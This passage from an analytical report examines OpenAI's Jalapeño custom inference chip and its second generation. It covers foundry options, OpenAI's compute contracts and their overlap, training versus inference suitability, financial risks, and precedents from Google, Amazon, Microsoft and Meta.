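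Cheaper wafers would not be a good enough reason to use Samsung. If TSMC charged $20,000 for each 3-nanometer wafer, the compute dies for a gigawatt would cost about $330 million to $530 million, or 2–4% of the roughly $14 billion that the memo implies for a gigawatt of chips. If Samsung charged 20% less, OpenAI would save $70 million to $110 million per gigawatt and would have to deploy about five to seven gigawatts of Samsung-made chips to recover $500 million.

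A second version of the chip could pay for itself much sooner if it added supply. If OpenAI could not get enough of its own chips, it would have to leave data-center power unused or buy more chips from Nvidia. Jensen Huang's estimate implies that Nvidia's products cost at least $25 billion per gigawatt, $11 billion more than the figure from the memo. Even if the actual difference were only a quarter of that, the second version would pay for itself after about 180 megawatts of extra supply.

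That calculation works only if Samsung's chips are additional. If the shortage is in HBM or data centers, a second foundry would leave OpenAI with processors it could not use. TSMC's packaging capacity may also limit Jalapeño's output more than its wafer supply does, and in that case sending Samsung-made dies to TSMC for packaging would not help much. Samsung's agreement with Broadcom includes packaging, which makes Samsung more useful as a second source.

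Two versions of a chip would also have drawbacks that are hard to put in dollars. They might run at different speeds or draw different amounts of power. OpenAI's engineers plan in detail when data will arrive at each core, so they might have to tune their software separately for each version, though Codex could do some of that work. The hardware team would also have less time for the next generation, and it is already working on three.

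A second foundry would protect OpenAI against an accident, a failed manufacturing process or a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips. It would also help OpenAI negotiate with TSMC. Serious talks with Samsung might give OpenAI some of that bargaining power even without a production order, so public praise of Samsung is not proof of one.

### What it would mean for Broadcom and TSMC

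Broadcom would probably keep its role if Samsung made a later chip. Hock Tan included Gen 2 in Broadcom's forecast for 2028, so Broadcom expects to supply it. In November, Jie still described the accelerators as chips that OpenAI develops with Broadcom.

Samsung could even strengthen Broadcom's position. The agreement with Samsung may partly explain why Broadcom says it has secured enough supply for its forecasts. Broadcom could also earn more from engineering if OpenAI paid it to prepare the same chip for two foundries. Broadcom would have more reason to worry if OpenAI began working directly with Samsung on physical design, but there is no good evidence of that so far.

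TSMC would lose little at first. A gigawatt of Jalapeños a year takes roughly 1,400 to 2,200 wafers a month, and TSMC could probably sell that capacity to another customer while demand is this high. A successful Samsung-made accelerator would matter more in the long run, because it would show Broadcom's other customers that they had an alternative to TSMC. TSMC's position in Jalapeño looks secure, since OpenAI would have little time to use a Samsung version before Gen 2 replaced it.

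## OpenAI's own chips within its data-center plans

OpenAI's own chips account for about a third of the computing capacity it has announced. They will probably make up well under 1% of its capacity in use at the end of 2026, and less than 10% a year later. Nearly all the rest will be accelerators from Nvidia and other chipmakers, mostly rented from cloud companies. OpenAI's chips could handle much of its computing by the end of 2028, but only if Gen 2 arrives on time.

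### How the deals have changed since 2025

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced chip deals for 26 gigawatts: 10 with Nvidia, 10 with Broadcom and, according to TrendForce (2025), at least 6 with AMD. Nvidia also planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, CIO Dive reported. That plan was only a letter of intent, and in early 2026 it shrank to a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). It is unclear how much of the 10-gigawatt Nvidia target remains.

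In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity from SB Energy for 20 years at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI (2026) says it will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and that the project still needs permits and financing. The campus may use only Nvidia's accelerators, so OpenAI can't install its Jalapeño or Gen 2 chips there.

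Nvidia got this exclusivity in return for helping SB Energy borrow. According to NVIDIA (2026), Nvidia is backing the land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on the other 3.75. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reports that Nvidia first considered a guarantee of as much as $250 billion but cut it to less than $120 billion. The final limit on the guarantee is $105 billion.

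Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that Nvidia pays under its guarantee only if OpenAI fails to pay its rent or becomes insolvent. The owners would then look for a new tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum for a building were $10 billion and a new lease brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion and could then claim it back from OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) instead described the guarantee as money Nvidia had agreed to spend.

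OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the total has since doubled. Its contract with Amazon started at $38 billion over seven years, according to the trade publication Capacity, and now seems to be worth about $138 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X accelerators over six years. That capacity may count toward AMD's 6 gigawatts.

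Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture with Oracle and SoftBank, and has since become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-center plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). In April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its 2029 goal of having 10 gigawatts under contract in the United States. The research group Epoch AI surveyed the seven US Stargate sites and found more than 9 gigawatts planned. It estimated that the most advanced site, in Abilene, Texas, was running at 0.6 gigawatts. In July, OpenAI added a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia at a cost of $30 billion (Collins, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, 2026).

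### The commitments in late 2026

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's signed contracts for computing power at $730.4 billion in mid-November. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so AIStockWire works from suppliers' filings and company announcements, and it counts some contracts at their maximum value. It does not list Amazon's share separately. Subtracting the other suppliers' shares leaves $138 billion, which could include smaller contracts as well as Amazon's. If all $138 billion is Amazon's, the total includes nothing for the chips from AMD and Broadcom.

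| Supplier or site | Amount | Dates | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts | From the second half of 2026 | Letter of intent, current status unclear |
| SB Energy and Nvidia, Ohio | About 8 gigawatts | 2028 to 2032, on a 20-year lease | Lease agreement, dependent on permits and financing |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | Purchase agreement |
| TensorWave | 457 megawatts of AMD chips | Six years | Supply deal |
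| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | By the end of 2029 | Supply agreements, and a term sheet for the racks |
| Cerebras | About $20 billion | First signed in January 2026 | Contract, partly cancelable |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | First $38 billion over seven years | Contract, cancellation terms not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Agreed in October 2025 | Contract, cancellation terms not disclosed |
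| Oracle | $300 billion, for 4.5 gigawatts | $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031 | Contract, cancellation terms not disclosed |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Through 2029 | Contract, partly cancelable |
| Seven US Stargate sites | More than 9 gigawatts | Abilene running, the others in development | Sites, partly covered by Oracle's contract |
| Georgia | 3.2 gigawatts, $30 billion | Announced in July 2026 | Planned campus |

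The rows overlap, so adding up the gigawatts would count some capacity twice. OpenAI makes deals with chipmakers for accelerators, cloud companies for working systems, and developers for buildings, and the same gigawatt can appear in more than one deal. At the Stargate site in New Mexico, for example, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

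### How large a share the custom chips have

The fairest way to calculate the custom chips' share is to compare them only with other chip deals, or with OpenAI's total plan. That plan was 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to an April 2026 investor memo reported in taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

| Measure | Custom chips (gigawatts) | Total (gigawatts) | Custom share |
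|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deals announced in 2025 | 10 | 26 | 38% |
| The same, plus Ohio and TensorWave | 10 | 34.5 | 29% |
| Plan for 2030 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Running at the end of 2026 (estimate) | 0.0016 | 5.7 | 0.03% |
| Running at the end of 2027 (estimate) | 0.3 to 1.3 | 10 | 3–13% |

The estimate for 2026 assumes that OpenAI starts with ten pairs of Jalapeño racks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented and most of it on Nvidia chips. The table assumes that this capacity triples again in 2026. Jalapeño's share would be tiny even without that growth, because ten pairs of racks would be less than 0.1% of the 2025 total.

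The memo predicted a total in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts for 2027 (Quartz, 2026). The table uses 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which allows for some delay. Broadcom's planned chips would make up 13% of that if all 1.3 gigawatts were running by then. Most of them will probably leave the factory late in the year, so a share of 3–7% is more likely.

If Jalapeño does 1.5 times as much work per watt as the rest of OpenAI's fleet, it would provide about 10% of the company's computing with 7% of the power. The advantage will be smaller where the rest of the fleet uses Rubin chips.

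### Which chips do which work

Axios reported in August that Jalapeño isn't designed for training, which leaves OpenAI highly dependent on Nvidia and others. Richard Ho told Axios that Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD are all part of the computing OpenAI needs.

In training, the chips run text through the model, work backward through its layers to calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. They process text in large batches, so arithmetic speed matters more than memory bandwidth. Training also usually needs more numerical precision than serving.

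According to the specifications Epoch AI uses, Jalapeño is about two thirds as fast as Nvidia's GB200 in eight-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than Jalapeño's fastest format. But its rated power is much lower, so it performs about 16% more eight-bit operations per watt. Slow arithmetic therefore doesn't fully explain why OpenAI limits the chip to inference.

The network is probably a better explanation. OpenAI can closely link 2,048 Jalapeños in one group, but training a frontier model takes many times more chips, all exchanging weight updates. Shan and colleagues report that each host processor tray, which serves eight accelerators, has 400 gigabits a second of ordinary data-center networking. Each accelerator therefore gets about 6 gigabytes a second, compared with 200 gigabytes a second between racks in the same group. Unless OpenAI added another network, a large training run would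 lack enough bandwidth between groups.

Chip failures are also more disruptive in training. A failure while serving users loses a few requests, but one during training can interrupt work on thousands of other chips. OpenAI has years of experience training on Nvidia's hardware and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In 2025 Tom's Hardware argued that few companies would accept the effort of leaving CUDA. Codex seems to have reduced that effort for inference, but OpenAI has not shown that Codex can do the same for training.

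Some training also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference, so Jalapeño could do that part while Nvidia's chips update the model's weights. OpenAI has not announced such an arrangement, but Shan and colleagues report that the chip team is interested in how to use a million attempts at once.

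Cerebras competes with Jalapeño more directly than Nvidia does. Its processor is about the size of a dinner plate, large enough to keep a lot of data on the chip, and is known for answering single users very quickly. Jalapeño's biggest lead over Blackwell was also in single-user speed. Cerebras's processors are available now, while most Jalapeños won't arrive until late 2027. After that, OpenAI will have less reason to pay for both, and it could presumably cut back on Cerebras more easily than on most suppliers because the contract is partly cancelable.

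### Sarah Friar's case for buying and owning

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, explained this mixture in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) on the day OpenAI released Jalapeño's test results. She described the strategy as "build for breadth, own for leverage". She argued that OpenAI should buy from many suppliers because different chips are best at different jobs and the best chip keeps changing, and that it should design its own hardware only "where co-design creates a meaningful advantage".

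OpenAI writes both its models and the software that serves them, and it knows what its inference traffic looks like, so its engineers can adjust the models and software together to suit that traffic. It can also send urgent work to expensive systems and bulk work to cheap ones.

Friar also writes that having credible alternatives lets OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline". Lower prices from suppliers could be worth more than the savings from the chip itself. Jensen Huang's estimate implies that 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's products would cost at least $250 billion, so a 1% discount would save at least $2.5 billion. Reuters' sources put the full cost of an ambitious chip program at up to about $1 billion, which means Jalapeño could pay for its own development even if it served few users.

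There is some evidence that OpenAI can bargain this way. To become OpenAI's second GPU supplier, AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, if the partners meet certain targets. Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more* described the deal as giving OpenAI leverage over Nvidia. But OpenAI got those terms before it had its own chip, and nobody seems to have reported that Nvidia has lowered any price because of Jalapeño.

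Nvidia also has plenty of leverage. While accelerators are scarce, it can sell them to other companies, so a customer's threat to buy fewer has little force. According to Tom's Hardware, even Amazon and Google reportedly warn Huang before they announce a competing chip. The Ohio campus suggests that Nvidia has found a way to counter custom chips by backing a building with its credit in return for keeping other accelerators out.

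Friar was writing for investors as well as customers, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Her most detailed comparison, on GPT-OSS, was with an older Nvidia chip. The general argument for OpenAI having its own chip doesn't depend on that result, because a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on accelerators has good reason to own an alternative, even one that is only about as good as the chips it can buy.

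### What could go wrong

The cost of designing the chips is one of the smaller risks. Even if each of the three generations cost $1 billion to design, the total would be less than 0.4% of the $856 billion that OpenAI expected in July to spend on computing and infrastructure through 2030. In February, the company had given investors a figure of about $600 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), although the July figure may cover more kinds of spending.

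Dependence on Broadcom is a bigger problem. If OpenAI fell out with Broadcom, it would have to find another company to handle the physical design, factory capacity and financing, and it might lose a year or more. OpenAI now depends less on Nvidia and more on Broadcom, which has lower margins, so the change reduces what OpenAI pays for chips more than it reduces its dependence on suppliers.

A delay would erode Jalapeño's advantage because the chips OpenAI can buy keep improving. If their work per watt doubles every two years, Jalapeño's 1.5-fold lead over Blackwell in bulk work would last about 14 months, or 22 if the B0 revision delivers its full 25% improvement. OpenAI measured that lead in August 2026, and most of the Jalapeño chips are due around the end of 2027, some 16 months later. Jalapeño's lead is larger when users need fast answers, so a delay would hurt it most in cheap bulk work.

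Models may also change in ways the engineers did not foresee. OpenAI conceived Jalapeño in late 2024, and the chips will probably still be running in 2030. If OpenAI suddenly needed more computing for training, it could move Nvidia chips to that work but not Jalapeño chips. It also has no plans to sell Jalapeño to other companies, so it would have to keep any surplus.

OpenAI's finances are the most serious risk. In the July presentation, which the Financial Times obtained, the company projected that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. But the July projection assumed that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year.

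The contracts leave little room in that plan. OpenAI has signed for about $670 billion of computing, or 78% of the $856 billion, not counting Oracle's $60 billion for 2031. The remaining $186 billion would just cover the $180 billion that 10 gigawatts of custom chips could cost to produce, leaving almost nothing for AMD's accelerators or the Georgia campus. The budget is probably less tight than this, because other contracts may also run past 2030 and partners such as Microsoft may buy some of the chips. But if revenue falls short, OpenAI will have to cut some of its planned spending.

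The custom chips could be among the first things OpenAI cuts back, even though they should be cheap to run. Someone has to pay for wafers and memory long before the chips serve any users, whereas OpenAI pays for the Ohio campus only as it opens. AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. If those contracts are hard to cancel, OpenAI would have to look for savings in orders it has not yet placed, which probably include most of the Broadcom chips.

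Political opposition to data centers could help OpenAI's chips. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after campaigning for curbs on data-center construction, and that voters approved dozens of local limits. OpenAI responded by promising to pay for grid upgrades and to use less power when demand is high. New limits would make it harder to find space for Jalapeño, but they would make every watt more valuable, which would help the most efficient chips.

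### How long custom chips took elsewhere

Google is the most encouraging precedent. It put its first TPU into its data centers in 2015. Like Jalapeño, that chip did only inference. The second generation added training two years later. Google now relies heavily on TPUs for its own models, but reaching that point took more than a decade and seven generations of chips.

Amazon took about five years to reach a similar point with one large customer. It announced Trainium, its training chip, at the end of 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the second version made up roughly half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured in power, by the end of 2025. This was faster than Amazon would have managed with ordinary cloud customers, because Anthropic had worked closely with Amazon and had an entire campus of the chips in Indiana.

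Microsoft and Meta both presented AI accelerators in 2023. Broadcom was shipping Meta's in production volumes by the summer of 2026, but neither company appears to have replaced Nvidia's chips with its own for most of its advanced AI work.

Anthropic uses custom chips without designing any. It rents Trainium from Amazon and uses Google's TPUs, and it confirmed only in August 2026 that it was looking into designing its own, according to Axios. OpenAI has a head start in chip design, as Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) points out, but Anthropic is several years ahead in the amount of work it runs on custom chips.

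Broadcom's forecast for OpenAI is very ambitious compared with these examples. It would take OpenAI from a few racks to more than 5 gigawatts in two years. OpenAI has advantages that Google lacked in 2015, including an experienced team, AI that writes much of the software, and a partner that has already built several generations of TPUs. But it also needs far more chips than Google did then, at a time when factories, memory and power are scarce.

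### The place of Gen 2

If Gen 2 enters service in 2028, it could help make custom chips one of OpenAI's main sources of computing. If OpenAI's total capacity grows at a steady percentage rate from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 30 at the end of 2030, it would reach about 14 gigawatts at the end of 2028. The 5 gigawatts or more that Broadcom forecasts for 2028 would then be over a third of OpenAI's capacity, or about 44% if it is added to the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027. Broadcom has not said how much of its 2028 forecast would be Gen 2.

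Those chips would need buildings outside Ohio. They would probably take over much of the work of answering users, which would free Nvidia's accelerators for training. If Gen 2 could also train models, as Google's second TPU could, OpenAI would have an alternative to Nvidia for training, where Nvidia's position is strongest.

If Gen 2 is a year late, OpenAI could order more Jalapeños, provided Broadcom can get the wafers and memory. OpenAI already has the software for them, but by 2028 they would compete with newer chips from Nvidia and AMD. At another 1.3 gigawatts a year, custom chips would make up about 18% of the fleet at the end of 2028.

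OpenAI could also fill the gap with bought or rented accelerators. The Ohio campus would not help much, because only its first 800 megawatts are due in 2028. Replacing 3 gigawatts of Gen 2 with Nvidia's products might cost up to $33 billion more, based on the difference between Huang's estimate and the leaked financing memo. That is about 4% of OpenAI's planned spending through 2030, so a late Gen 2 would be expensive but would not stop the data-center plans. It would also leave OpenAI with a weaker alternative when it negotiates new supply for the years after 2029.
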